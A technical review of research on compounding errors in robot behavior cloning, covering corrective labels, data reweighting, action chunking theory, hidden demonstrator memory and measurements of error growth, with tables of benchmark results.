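Contact between objects breaks the assumption that small changes have small effects. Suppose a demonstration shows a peg above a hole and then 2 mm inside it. A smooth model that has learned only free motion may predict that a peg 1 mm to the left can reach the same final position by moving 1 mm right and 2 mm down. On the real robot, the peg hits the rim, which is missing from the model, and the calculated action pushes the peg harder against it.

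CCIL reduces this risk by allowing the model to change steeply at some recorded points and discarding labels from unreliable regions. To test it, Ke and colleagues added walls that the pendulum bounced off. CCIL still improved on cloning, but by less than it did without the walls. Labels from a model trained without the smoothness penalty helped only slightly.

#### Results in simulation and on a robot

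Ke and colleagues used few demonstrations because plain cloning solves most of their tasks with enough data. The table shows average scores over ten training runs on eight simulated tasks. They tested the learned policies with noise added to sensors and actions, but measured the demonstrator without it.

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | Cloning with state noise | CCIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
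| Hopper (one-legged hopping) | 25 | 1,984 | 1,564 | 2,631 | 3,234 |
| Walker (two-legged walking) | 20 | 1,923 | 2,893 | 3,538 | 4,592 |
| Ant (four-legged walking) | 10 | 2,965 | 3,777 | 3,338 | 3,880 |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 50 | 8,309 | 8,469 | 8,757 | 12,135 |
| Pulling a coffee mug | 50 | 3,553 | 3,073 | 4,168 | 4,410 |
| Pressing a button | 50 | 3,693 | 3,663 | 3,775 | 3,896 |
| Pushing a coffee mug | 50 | 1,288 | 2,551 | 2,484 | 4,488 |
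| Closing a drawer | 50 | 3,247 | 4,227 | 4,145 | 4,329 |

CCIL had a higher average than plain cloning on every task, although some differences were small compared with the variation between runs. State noise was less consistent, doing better than CCIL on three tasks and worse than plain cloning on three others. CCIL also did best in a simulated car race with a laser scanner, where the training data was a single demonstration.

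Deshpande, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Data Efficient Behavior Cloning for Fine Manipulation via Continuity-based Corrective Labels*, then tested CCIL on a physical robot that inserted a gear and grasped a coin and a small cube. They found that the corrective labels could significantly improve imitation even though the tasks involved contact, and that the labels helped most when there were few demonstrations. Filtering the labels by the model's estimated error improved results further.

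CCIL needs no extra time from the demonstrator, but engineers have to train a model and choose its smoothness limit, the size of Δ and the distance at which to reject labels. Images remain difficult because small movements can change many pixels abruptly. Ke and colleagues also note that returning to demonstrated states does not guarantee that a policy finishes the task. It might instead stay within a small set of familiar states.

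### Reweighting the recorded examples

Some datasets contain the right states in the wrong proportions. Suppose a robot moves through several rooms, and the camera in one room records a tenth as often as the others. Cloning then gives that room too little weight, even though every recorded action is correct. The dataset does not need new corrections if the existing examples cover the states that matter.

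Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024) propose DrilDICE in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*. The algorithm addresses the difference between the recorded states and those the demonstrator normally visits, which can come from biased recording or incomplete episodes. It does not address noisy demonstrators or changes in how the environment works.

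DrilDICE trains the policy against the worst plausible weighting of the recorded states. It considers only weightings that match the visits of some possible policy, because otherwise the worst case would put all the weight on the state with the largest error. This restriction, the *Bellman flow constraint*, requires the visits to each state to equal the episodes that start there plus the arrivals from other states, with later visits discounted. A penalty also keeps the weights close to the original data.

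In the version of DrilDICE that uses a smoothed total variation distance for this penalty, a recorded step from s to s′ receives the weight

w = max( 0, 1 + artanh(2e/α) ), with e = ℓ(s) + γ·ν(s′) − ν(s).

Here ℓ(s) is the policy's current error at s, γ is the discount factor, ν is a learned function that enforces the flow constraint, and α is the strength of the penalty on changing the weights. An example with e = 0 keeps its weight of 1. The weight rises to about 1.55 at e = 0.25α and falls to 0 when e is below about −0.38α. The algorithm alternates between updating ν and training the policy on the weighted examples.

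Seo and colleagues created such shifts in Four Rooms, a grid where an agent must get from a start to a goal. They changed how often each room or action appeared in the data. The baselines included worst-case weighting without the flow constraint and methods that match the recorded state distribution. They report that DrilDICE outperformed existing offline methods under these shifts across their experiments.

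The method needs no further demonstrations, but it has to train ν along with the policy, and the recordings must include the next state after each action. Unlike ALICE, it does not need a simulator to find out which states the learned policy visits. It cannot supply a recovery that is missing from the recordings.

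## Predicting several actions at once

*Action chunking* changes the policy's output rather than the recordings it learns from, unlike noise and corrective labels, which change the training data. The policy predicts the next k actions, called an action chunk, from a single observation. The robot executes the first n of these actions open loop before the policy receives a new observation and predicts another chunk. Training is ordinary cloning, except that the target is the demonstrator's next k actions instead of one.

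The prediction length k and the execution length n are chosen separately. A robot that takes 20 actions per second might predict 20 actions, execute 10 and discard the rest, so the policy responds to its camera only twice per second. Older systems often predicted sequences too, but typically executed only the first action before predicting again. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, trace chunking in its present form to two methods from 2023, ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) and Diffusion Policy. Chunking has since become the standard interface for robot policies, according to Nomura, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Action Chunking via Movement-Primitive Representations for Imitation Learning*. These policies include large vision-language-action models, which take camera images and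 written instructions as input.

There is less agreement on why chunking works so well. One explanation comes from control theory and deals directly with compounding errors.

### Letting an error die out before reacting to it

On the plant x′ = 0.95x + u, the harmful policy u = 0.1x made deviations grow by 5% per step, whereas with no action they would shrink by 5% per step. The growth comes entirely from the policy's wrong reaction to each new state, so a policy that reacts less often may do less harm.

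Suppose a network receives the deviation x and predicts the actions 0.1x, 0.09x, 0.081x and so on, each 10% smaller than the last. The first action is the same mistake as before. If the robot executes ℓ of these actions before the next observation, the deviation changes by a factor of 3·0.95^ℓ − 2·0.9^ℓ.

| Actions executed per observation | Change in the deviation over one chunk | Deviation after 200 steps, starting from 0.001 |
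|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.05 | 17 |
| 10 | × 1.10 | 0.0066 |
| 20 | × 0.83 | 0.00016 |
| 40 | × 0.36 | 0.0000057 |

In a long chunk, the deviation first rises by up to 14%, then falls because the actions shrink and the plant returns to its target by itself. With chunks of 15 or more actions, the plant ends each chunk closer to the target than it started.

This works only because the predicted actions shrink over the chunk. If the network predicted 0.1x for every step, each chunk of length ℓ would multiply the deviation by 2 − 0.95^ℓ, which is close to 2 when ℓ is large.

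Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. They assume that the plant is open-loop stable with constants C and ρ, so the effect of any difference shrinks at least as fast as Cρᵗ, and that the policy's action changes by at most L per unit change in the state. They also assume that the chunk is the sequence of actions that some policy would take on some imagined plant, and that this policy and plant are stable together with the same constants. In the example, the policy is u = 0.1x and the imagined plant is x′ = 0.8x + u, where deviations shrink by 10% per step. This policy and imagined plant need not resemble the demonstrator's policy and the real plant.

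The proof compares two rollouts whose states differ by d at the start of a chunk:

1. On the imagined plant, the difference after s steps is at most Cρˢ·d, so the actions at that step differ by at most LCρˢ·d.
2. The real plant damps the effect of this difference over the remaining ℓ − 1 − s steps. At most LC²ρ^(ℓ−1)·d is left at the end of the chunk, whichever step the difference came from.
3. Adding the effects of all ℓ actions and the remainder of the original difference gives at most (1+L)·C²·ℓ·ρ^(ℓ−1)·d.

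The factor ℓ grows linearly and ρ^(ℓ−1) shrinks exponentially, so in a long enough chunk the difference shrinks. Zhang and colleagues require it to shrink by at least a factor of ρ^(ℓ/2), which is possible if

ℓ > log(poly(L, C)) / log(1/ρ),

where poly(L, C) stands for a polynomial in L and C. The whole rollout is then stable, and

trajectory error ≤ K · (squared action error on the demonstrator's states, summed over the episode).

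K depends on L, C and ρ but not on the horizon. The corresponding bound for noise injection contained a factor of H.

The required chunk length depends only logarithmically on L and C, but it grows quickly as the contraction rate ρ approaches 1. For C = L = 1, the inequality in the proof requires at least 11 actions if ρ = 0.5, 104 if ρ = 0.9, and about 1,600 if ρ = 0.99. Zhang and colleagues describe the necessary chunks as short, which is true for plants that settle within a few steps. The condition is also stricter than necessary. In the example with ρ = 0.95 and L = 0.1, it requires 216 actions, but 40 are enough for the guaranteed rate.

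Simchowitz and colleagues' exponential lower bound for stable plants covers only Markovian policies, which choose each action from the current state alone. Chunking avoids the bound because most actions in a chunk depend on an earlier state. A policy that predicts 20 actions but executes only the first before its next observation is still Markovian, so the bound applies to it.

Zhang and colleagues compared executing longer chunks of actions with predicting further ahead on Tool Hang, a difficult task from the Robomimic benchmark of simulated robot manipulation. The demonstrator was a deterministic network that received the full state. Executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved success, while predicting further ahead had a small effect that did not last. On HalfCheetah, a running task that is unstable without feedback, chunking ruined performance, as expected from the theory.

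### Older observations or fewer decisions

A policy that predicts actions in chunks makes fewer decisions and bases most of its actions on old observations. Many people attribute the benefits of chunking to the smaller number of decisions, because it shortens the effective horizon over which errors can compound.

Lazzati and colleagues separate the two effects with a *delayed policy*, which chooses a new action at every step based on the observation from k steps earlier. It makes as many decisions as an ordinary single-step policy.

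Their theory assumes a deterministic plant in which two states that receive the same action end up no further apart than they were, and a change in the action moves the next state by at most the size of that change. The learned policy and the reward must be similarly smooth. The assumption about the plant is weaker than the open-loop stability of Zhang and colleagues because deviations don't have to shrink.

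Even on such a plant, a single-step policy's errors can grow exponentially. Suppose a robot on a flat field moves by exactly the amount it chooses, and the demonstrator always walks one meter north. The learned policy also walks north, but at each step it moves east by ε plus its current distance from the demonstrator's line. On the demonstrator's states, its error is ε. In a rollout, its distance from the line is ε after one step, 3ε after two, 7ε after three and (2ᵗ − 1)ε after t steps. If the reward at each step is 1 minus this distance, the rollout gap over H steps is of order 2ᴴ·ε.

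If the policy instead executes chunks of k actions, every error in a chunk depends on the distance at its start. The distance then grows by a factor of about k + 1 per chunk, where it would have grown by 2ᵏ before. Lazzati and colleagues prove that a chunked policy has a gap of at most order

(k+1)^(H/k) · ε,

provided that it predicts each of the demonstrator's next actions to within ε. They prove the same bound for a policy with a delay of k steps. For H = 100 and k = 10, the factor is 2.6 × 10¹⁰, compared with about 10³⁰ for the single-step policy.

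The delayed policy gets this improvement without making fewer decisions, so the improvement comes from the older observations. Earlier states in a rollout have had less time to drift from the training data. If the policy can predict from such a state what the demonstrator would do k steps later, its action may be better than one based on the current state.

In the example with the field, the delayed policy stays closer to the line than the chunked one, even though its observations are always 10 steps old and the chunked policy's are only 4.5 steps old on average. After 100 steps, a policy with a delay of 10 steps is about 4.7 × 10⁷·ε from the line, and a policy with chunks of 10 is 2.6 × 10¹⁰·ε away. Lazzati and colleagues note that their bound for delays is loose, and that a delay of k steps roughly corresponds to chunks of 2k.

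The ratio is similar for the plant x′ = 0.95x + u. Suppose the policy uses the same fading predictions but always executes the one made d steps ago, which is 0.1·0.9ᵈ times the deviation when the prediction was made. Deviations then shrink if d is at least 7, whereas a chunk needed 15 actions.

The factor of 2.6 × 10¹⁰ is too large to guarantee anything about a real robot. The reward in the field example has no lower limit, but if each step earned between 0 and 1 point, no policy could lose more than H points. The bound is therefore more useful for comparing the methods than for predicting their performance. If the chunk length is a fixed fraction of the episode, the bound grows only polynomially with H. For example, chunks a quarter of the episode long give (k+1)⁴·ε.

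The difference is also much smaller when each action is a target position that the arm nearly reaches within one step. Lazzati and colleagues remark that the worst-case gap is then of order H²·ε for a single-step policy and H²·ε/k for both alternatives. For H = 100 and k = 10, the factors multiplying ε are 10,000 and 1,000.

### Success rates on simulated tasks

Lazzati and colleagues compared the three methods on two benchmarks. Libero-90 has 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and they trained one diffusion policy on camera images for all 90. Libero-10 is a smaller set of tasks from the same benchmark. From Robomimic, they used four tasks with 200 demonstrations each and gave the policy the objects' positions directly.

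Every network predicted 20 actions from one observation, and the methods differed only in how they executed those actions. The single-step method executed the first action and predicted again. At every step, the delayed method executed an action predicted from an earlier observation, which was five steps old on Libero. The table shows the percentage of successful rollouts, averaged over 10 or 15 training runs. For Robomimic, it shows the best result among the few chunk lengths and delays tested.

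| Task | Single-step | Chunked | Delayed | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90, the delayed policy outperformed the chunked one, so the gain there can't depend on making fewer decisions. Part of the gain may come from human demonstrators relying on memory, because an older observation can make their next action easier to predict. However, on several tasks the single-step policy fit held-out demonstrations about as well as the chunked one but succeeded much less often. That difference must arise during rollouts, as compounding errors would.

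The advantage of chunking over single-step execution also shrank with more data, from 39 percentage points with 10 demonstrations per task to 31 with 25 and 20 with 50. On three other sets of Libero tasks, chunks of 10 raised the success rate of π0.5, a large pretrained vision-language-action model, by only 1 to 8 points. Lazzati and colleagues suspect that the single-step version of π0.5 did so well partly because pauses had been removed from its training data.

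Too long a delay can lower the success rate. On Libero-10, it fell from about 87% with a delay of 5 steps to 64% with a delay of 15, while chunks of 15 actions still succeeded in 88% of rollouts. A chunk always begins with an action based on a fresh observation, which may be why chunking avoided this decline.

Another common explanation is that a chunk is a coherent plan, so the policy doesn't switch strategies in the middle of a movement. To test this, Lazzati and colleagues used the same observations in the same order as a chunked policy, but sampled a new prediction for each action, so consecutive actions no longer came from one plan. The success rate was 93.5% on Libero-90 and 75.2% on Tool Hang, at least as high as with intact chunks.

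This conclusion holds for the 15 to 20 actions per second in their experiments. At 50 to 60 actions per second, delayed policies could not match chunking. Performance improved a lot when the experimenters treated each group of five consecutive actions as one. People adjust visually guided movements only about 2 to 10 times per second, so at high rates many consecutive recorded actions belong to the same small movement, which makes it useful to predict them together.

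### Mixing several delays

On Robomimic, a single delay recovered only part of the benefit of chunking. On Tool Hang, it raised success from 28.0% to 51.6%, half the gain from chunking, which reached 75.2%.

Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to *implicit ensembling*. An ensemble is a group of separately trained predictors used together so that their individual errors matter less. When a network learns to predict 20 actions at once, it learns to predict each recorded action from up to 20 observations, made 0 to 19 steps earlier. In effect, it has a separate predictor for each delay. A chunked policy uses these predictors in turn, whereas a delayed policy always uses the same one.

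If that is the reason, a policy that mixes the delays in another way should do as well as a chunked one. To test this, the experimenters drew a random delay at each step, usually from 0 to 9 steps, and executed the action predicted from the observation made that many steps earlier. This came within about 3 points of chunking on every task and beat it on Libero-90. On Tool Hang, it reached 71.8%.

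The experimenters repeated the comparison on a physical Franka robot arm, which put a carrot in a bowl, took bread out of a toaster and put a piece of sushi in a cup. They recorded 50 demonstrations of each task and tested each method in 50 rollouts. Single-step execution did poorly. A fixed delay did better but did not generally match chunking, while random delays matched or exceeded chunking. The delays and chunk lengths were chosen in advance, so tuning can't explain the result.

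The random-delay test supports the claim that using several delays matters, but it is weaker evidence that the delays work like an ensemble. Ensembles often average their predictions, and averaging the actions predicted from the last several observations reduced the error on held-out Robomimic demonstrations almost as much as a real ensemble did. But on Tool Hang, averaging succeeded in only 42.2% of rollouts, a lower rate than with the best single delay. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that the random choice itself is important, though they don't establish why.

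They also built an explicit ensemble of five networks that differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of their training data. With chunking, the ensemble raised success from 12.6% to 41.5% on Transport and from 75.2% to 87.6% on Tool Hang. Here too, averaging was not always best, and on Tool Hang choosing among the networks at random worked much better. The method takes five times as much training, and averaging also requires running all five networks.

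### The price of acting on old observations

A chunked policy can't respond to new events until its next observation. If someone moves the cup just after the robot starts a chunk of 10 actions at 20 actions per second, the hand keeps moving toward the old position for up to half a second. At the same rate, a policy with a fixed delay of five steps always responds a quarter of a second late. Success rates on undisturbed tasks don't reflect these delays, so a chunk length that does well on a benchmark may be too long for a robot that works around people.

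Control engineers generally avoid long open-loop execution because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, small errors in the model of the plant and unexpected disturbances can make the planned actions wrong. The effect of a disturbance fades during the chunk if the plant is stable, but on the unstable plant x′ = 1.05x + u it grows by 63% over 10 steps and more than elevenfold over 50, even if the planned actions were perfect when the chunk began.

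The theory of Zhang and colleagues fits a robot arm better when the policy outputs target positions, because the low-level controller then makes the arm open-loop stable. If each action is instead a movement relative to the current position, two arms that start in slightly different poses and execute the same actions stay about as far apart as they started. This satisfies the weaker assumption of Lazzati and colleagues, but their bound still allows errors to grow exponentially when the chunk length is fixed. Only direct measurements can show how stable a particular robot is.

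Both theories also assume that small changes have small effects, but contact between objects can violate this assumption, as it did for CCIL. Lazzati and colleagues checked their assumption on one recorded episode of the Square task. Adding the commanded movement to the hand's position predicted quite well where the hand would be a few steps later, and most of the exceptions occurred while the robot was touching an object.

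Chunks can also make the robot's motion less smooth. Nomura and colleagues report that the commanded path is jerky within and between chunks, which makes real arms vibrate and repeatedly hit their speed limits. They represent each chunk as a smooth curve with a few coefficients, which they adjust so that the new curve passes through the last commanded action. The adjustment needs no retraining, but it does not reduce the delay in responding to a disturbance. Other researchers have tried to shorten that delay by mixing chunks of different lengths, training the policy to choose the length, or using a learned model of the environment to decide when to abandon a chunk.

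## Evidence on when compounding error limits cloned policies

Noise injection, corrective labels and action chunking can all limit compounding errors, and they raised success rates in many of the experiments above. Those gains alone don't prove that compounding errors limited the original policies, because noise and corrective labels also add variety to the data, and chunking changes which observations the policy acts on. Attributing the gains to reduced compounding requires an experiment that changes one possible cause and holds the others fixed.

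| Possible cause of failure | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding errors | Have the demonstrator label states that the policy reached, and compare with the same amount of ordinary data | The labels help more |
| Too few demonstrations | Record more from the same demonstrator | Held-out error falls and success rises |
| A demonstrator who uses memory | Give the policy a longer history, or use a demonstrator who sees only what the policy sees | The policy improves most when it observes often |
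| Several valid actions in one state | Compare a policy that outputs a single action with one that can represent several | Only the more flexible policy succeeds |
| Unstable training | Compare versions of the policy saved a few training steps apart | Success jumps while held-out error barely changes |

The first two causes are hard to separate because adding demonstrations both makes a first error rarer and covers more of the states that follow it.

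### Demonstrators who remember more than the policy sees

Most robot policies receive only the latest one or two camera images, while a person controlling the robot remembers much more, such as how long they have been waiting or which of two plans they chose.

Suppose a person holds a peg still above a hole for ten steps and then lowers it. The ten images look the same, and nine of the ten recorded actions are to wait. A policy that sees one image and copies these frequencies lowers the peg with 10% probability at each step, so in about 12% of rollouts it is still waiting after 20 steps. A policy that always picks the most common action never lowers the peg. If the policy instead predicts the whole sequence from an image taken just before the pause and executes it open loop, it can reproduce the pause and the lowering.

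Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that this is the main reason robots do better when they execute several actions per observation. They trained diffusion policies on four simulated tasks: attaching a leg to a table, pushing a T-shaped block to a target, mounting a gear, and doing four of seven kitchen chores. Each policy received two time steps of images and predicted 15 actions. They then varied how many of these actions the robot executed before its next observation.

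The table-leg task provides the cleanest comparison. One demonstrator was a program that chose its actions from the current and previous states, which the policy could also see. A second version of the program had memory that was hidden from the policy. It followed a hidden plan for each episode, stayed in some stages for up to 16 extra steps, and repeated its alignment movements a hidden number of times. A person also demonstrated the task by remote control.

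When the memoryless program gave the demonstrations, the policy did best when it observed after every action, and longer execution lengths lowered its success. When the person or the modified program gave them, intermediate lengths were best. The modified program differed from the memoryless one only in its added behaviors, so hidden memory was enough to make a longer execution length useful.

Replacing human demonstrations with those of a memoryless demonstrator had the same effect on the other three tasks, but those comparisons changed more than the demonstrator's memory. In the gear task, the experimenters added a little noise to the program's actions because perfect insertions would have covered too narrow a range of states. This noise also protects against compounding errors. In the kitchen task, only the policy trained on the program's data received the order of the chores as an extra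 input.

The failures also fit the explanation. At short execution lengths, the robot hovered over the table leg and repeated its approach without closing the gripper. In the kitchen, it approached the light switch, turned toward a knob and collided with it. An execution length of n carries the robot through any loop shorter than n steps. It also cuts the chance of making a new prediction at a particular ambiguous moment to about 1 in n.

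### More demonstrations and corrections

Zeng and colleagues then looked for compounding errors in the table-leg task. If these errors were the reason for long execution lengths, better coverage of the states the policy reaches should make short lengths more attractive.

With 100 demonstrations from the memoryless program, the policy did best when it executed four actions per observation. The program had no hidden memory, so hidden memory can't explain this result. With 200 demonstrations, the advantage of longer execution disappeared, and increasing the number to 1,000 changed the best length only slightly for either program. Compounding errors therefore affected the results when data was scarce, but mattered much less for the choice of execution length once the policy had a few hundred demonstrations.

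In a second test, they ran three rounds of HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger, on policies trained on 200 demonstrations. For each execution length, they collected 50 failed rollouts per round, and a person marked when each one began to go wrong. They reset the simulator to that moment, and the program that had given the original demonstrations completed the task. Each round added 40 of these corrections to the training data. With five execution lengths, two programs and three rounds, one person had to mark 1,500 failures.

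The corrections slightly shortened the best execution length for policies that copied the memoryless program, but did not noticeably change it for policies that copied the program with hidden memory. The corrections mostly repaired missed insertions and faulty screwing. They did not stop the robot from repeating its alignment movements, probably because the corrections came from the same program with the same hidden memory.

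These results are weaker evidence about how much harm compounding errors cause, because corrections can raise success at every execution length without changing which length is best. Zeng and colleagues report that their interventions sometimes did raise overall success, and missed insertions are the sort of failure that corrective data should fix. The experiment also lacks a comparison with 120 additional ordinary demonstrations, so it can't show how much of the gain came from labeling states the policy had reached. It also doesn't show how corrections would affect a large pretrained policy, because each network learned a single task from a few hundred episodes.

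The results of noise injection were even less certain. The experimenters disturbed the hidden-memory program in 10% to 40% of its episodes and recorded its intended actions. Some settings raised success both when the robot observed after every action and when it executed 8 or more actions at a time, with no clear shift toward short execution lengths.

Zeng and colleagues don't treat this as a clean test. The noise can make the data more ambiguous, since a disturbance may push the robot back across the point where the program moved to its next stage. The later actions recorded in each chunk also respond to disturbances that happened after the observation, so the policy can't predict them, which puts long execution lengths at a disadvantage.

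### Giving the policy a longer history

If a short history is the problem, a longer one should remove the need to execute many actions between observations. On the table-leg task with 200 human demonstrations, the best execution length was six when the policy received two time steps of history, and one or two when it received 16 or 20.

Zeng and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 demonstrations from the program with hidden memory. Policies with 12 to 20 time steps of history that executed fewer than four actions per observation reached a success rate of 93.2%. The best policy with two time steps executed six actions per observation and reached 90.6%. Each rate comes from 500 rollouts, so the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors. Both rates are also the best among several saved versions of the policy. The results support the claim that frequent observation can match open-loop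 execution, but they are weak evidence that it reaches a higher peak success rate. With 200 demonstrations from the same program, long-history policies still did poorly when they executed fewer than four actions per observation.

The experimenters also trained policies for two tasks on a pair of physical robot arms: tipping exactly one pill out of a bottle (516 demonstrations) and sliding a paper slip into a small plastic bag (540 demonstrations). The table shows the success rate over 20 trials for each combination.

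| Time steps of history | Pill, 2 actions | Pill, 4 actions | Pill, 8 actions | Slip, 2 actions | Slip, 4 actions | Slip, 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 60 | 75 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 8 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 85 | 70 | 55 |
| 12 | 75 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 65 | 65 |

When the robot executed two actions per observation, lengthening the history from 2 to 8 time steps raised the total from 22 to 35 successes in 40 trials, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The best short-history and long-history results are much closer, at 15 and 18 successes for the pill and 16 and 17 for the slip.

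A longer history does not always help. Success fell again with 12 time steps on both tasks, and in one of the two simulated versions of the block-pushing task, it dropped a lot as the history grew. A longer history also adds inputs that may differ from the training data, so it should worsen covariate shift. Success at short execution lengths rose anyway, which is evidence for hidden memory as the cause.

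However, some of the improvement might come from better recovery, because a policy with a history can use the robot's responses to its last few actions to correct itself. In the example from Simchowitz and colleagues, a policy with memory can tell whether the plant pushes left or right. The comparison between the two programs doesn't have this problem, because only the demonstrator changed.

Lazzati and colleagues reached a partly similar conclusion from policies that act on delayed observations, which can also supply missing memory. Their evidence that the robot doesn't need to stick to one plan is compatible with hidden memory. An observation made just before a pause, together with the number of steps since, indicates how far into the pause the robot should be, even if each action is sampled separately.

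### The disagreement over Tool Hang

Zhang and colleagues tried to rule out hidden memory in their Tool Hang experiment by using a deterministic demonstrator network that saw the full state and a learner with nearly the same architecture. Executing longer action chunks still helped. They concluded that chunking helps independently of missing information, though they expect hidden memory to contribute in other settings, such as when human demonstrations contain pauses.

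Zeng and colleagues found the opposite for memoryless demonstrators on their four tasks, at least with 200 or more demonstrations. They suggest two explanations for the Tool Hang result. First, Zhang and colleagues used relatively few demonstrations, which would have made compounding errors worse. Second, the demonstrator succeeded only about 70% of the time and the experimenters kept only its successful episodes. Zeng and colleagues suspect that this selection made the demonstrator's behavior depend on the past.

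The first explanation, compounding errors, agrees with the paper's data, since the policy also preferred longer execution when trained on only 100 demonstrations from a memoryless program. The second is hard to reconcile with the setup. A deterministic network takes the same action in a given state whether or not the episode later succeeds, so discarding failures can't make its actions depend on history. But discarding them does remove states in which the demonstrator got into trouble, which makes the recorded states less varied and again favors compounding errors.

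On this reading, the two groups disagree less about the mechanism than about how often it matters. Other differences between the experiments could also contribute. Zeng and colleagues' learners used camera images, while Zhang and colleagues' used object positions, and hanging a tool takes a long series of precise movements. Repeating the Tool Hang experiment with several times as many demonstrations would help settle the question. If longer execution kept its advantage, scarce data could not be the whole explanation. The advantage of chunking also shrank with more data in Lazzati and colleagues' Libero experiments, but their demonstrators were people, so the trend may mix both effects.

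### Tracking an injected error from state to state

These studies infer compounding from success rates. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, measures error growth directly. It covers twelve simulated manipulation tasks, including Tool Hang, from three benchmark collections.

The measurement starts from one state in an episode. The simulator replays the next actions twice from there, once unchanged and once with a small random error in the first action's movement command. The error is about as large as the trained policy's typical error on held-out demonstrations. If y_j is the outcome j steps later in the unchanged replay and ỹ_j the outcome in the disturbed one, Goyal fits a straight line to the logarithm of the distance between them:

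log ‖y_j − ỹ_j‖ ≈ α + λ·j.

The slope λ is the rate at which the error grows, or shrinks if λ is negative. The fit normally covers 24 steps, and Goyal averages the slope over eight random errors per state.

A state counts as *unstable* if the fitted growth at least doubles the error over the 24 steps (λ ≥ ln(2)/24, or about 0.029), and *stable* if it at least halves it. In both cases, the average slope must also differ from zero by at least 2.365 standard errors. All other states are *unresolved*.

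The table shows the share of recorded demonstration states in each category for four of the tasks. Goyal also fitted the same measurements over only the first 8 steps.

| Task | Stable, 24 steps | Unresolved, 24 steps | Unstable, 24 steps | Stable, 8 steps | Unresolved, 8 steps | Unstable, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a block | 0.0% | 78.9% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 30.3% | 69.7% |
| Tool Hang | 1.4% | 67.4% | 31.3% | 1.2% | 33.2% | 65.6% |
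| Making coffee | 5.5% | 76.1% | 18.4% | 5.2% | 52.8% | 42.0% |
| Opening a cabinet | 1.2% | 95.6% | 3.2% | 2.3% | 23.3% | 74.4% |

Clearly stable states were rare on every task, making up at most 5.5% of states when the fit covered 24 steps and 6.8% when it covered 8. But the share of unstable states depended heavily on the length of the fit. Errors typically grew quickly in the first few steps and then leveled off, so a short fit captures mostly the rise.

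#### What an unresolved state means

Most states are unresolved because the error changed too slowly, and only a few are unresolved because the measurement was too noisy. Of the 2,485 states from the block-lifting demonstrations, 543 passed the threshold for doubling or halving, and the sign of the slope was clear for 97% of those.

Errors that persist without growing may still do damage. If a hand makes 100 such errors of 1 mm in the same direction, it ends up 10 cm from its path. It stays much closer if the errors point in random directions or the policy corrects them.

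Fast growth followed by a plateau doesn't necessarily mean that the system amplifies errors. Suppose a wrong command sends the hand 1 cm too far, and the arm covers 40% of the remaining distance at each step. The deviation is 0.4 cm after one step, 0.78 cm after three and 0.98 cm after eight, and it levels off at 1 cm because the arm is only carrying out the wrong command. The fitted slope over 8 steps is still 0.11, above the 8-step threshold of 0.087, so the state counts as unstable. Over 24 steps, the slope is 0.017 and the state is unresolved. Goyal's median slopes over 24 steps lie between 0.006 and 0.026, so many of the measured states could be of this kind. The 24-step figures are therefore a better guide to lasting growth, and some states are unstable even by that measure.

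Tool Hang demonstrations had the highest median slope of the four Robomimic tasks, 0.026 compared with 0.015 for lifting a block. This fits the idea that errors do more harm in precise insertions, but four tasks are too few to establish it.

#### Whether the policy corrects the error

Goyal repeated the test with the policy observing and predicting again after every action. The policy controlled both the disturbed and the undisturbed rollout, using the same random numbers, so any differences came only from the injected error. The policies were diffusion networks trained for single tasks and, for the kitchen tasks, a public version of GR00T N1.5, NVIDIA's general-purpose robot model.

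Only 3 to 88 states per task were clearly stable with this feedback. Where an error grew under open-loop replay, the policy's feedback often slowed the growth enough to make the state unresolved, but it almost never made the error clearly shrink. A good demonstrator would steer back toward the path, but ordinary cloning gave these policies few examples of this. Goyal recommends training on disturbed states and recoveries.

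The chunking guarantee of Zhang and colleagues assumes that the physical system damps every error at a fixed rate, but Goyal's measurements suggest that this is rarely true over 8 to 24 steps. Lazzati and colleagues assume only that errors do not grow, which fits the many unresolved states better but does not fit the unstable ones. Since chunking raised success on several of the Robomimic tasks that Goyal measured, damping by the robot itself is probably not the only reason it helps.

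The rates also varied considerably within each task. A network given only camera images and the robot's own position readings could distinguish unstable from stable states better than chance on the demonstration and rollout data. In tests with enough examples, it rated a randomly chosen unstable state as more likely to be unstable than a randomly chosen stable one 63% to 94% of the time. It was much worse at predicting how fast an error would grow.

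None of these figures measure success. Each test injects a single error, so it does not show how errors add up over successive predictions or whether they make the robot fail. A deviation of 1 cm may be harmless on the way to a drawer but cause failure at the edge of a peg hole. Goyal also warns that the labels do not determine the best execution length.

### Several valid actions in the same state

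A cloned policy can also fail because the demonstrator used several distinct strategies. For example, if some demonstrations go left at a fork and others go right, a network can average the two. If benchmark demonstrations often contained such choices, diffusion policies and other methods that can represent several options might have succeeded for reasons largely unrelated to compounding error.

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, estimated how common these choices are. They found groups of similar recorded states, clustered the action sequences that followed, and counted the clusters. On four artificial navigation tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 true strategies, their estimates were 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92.

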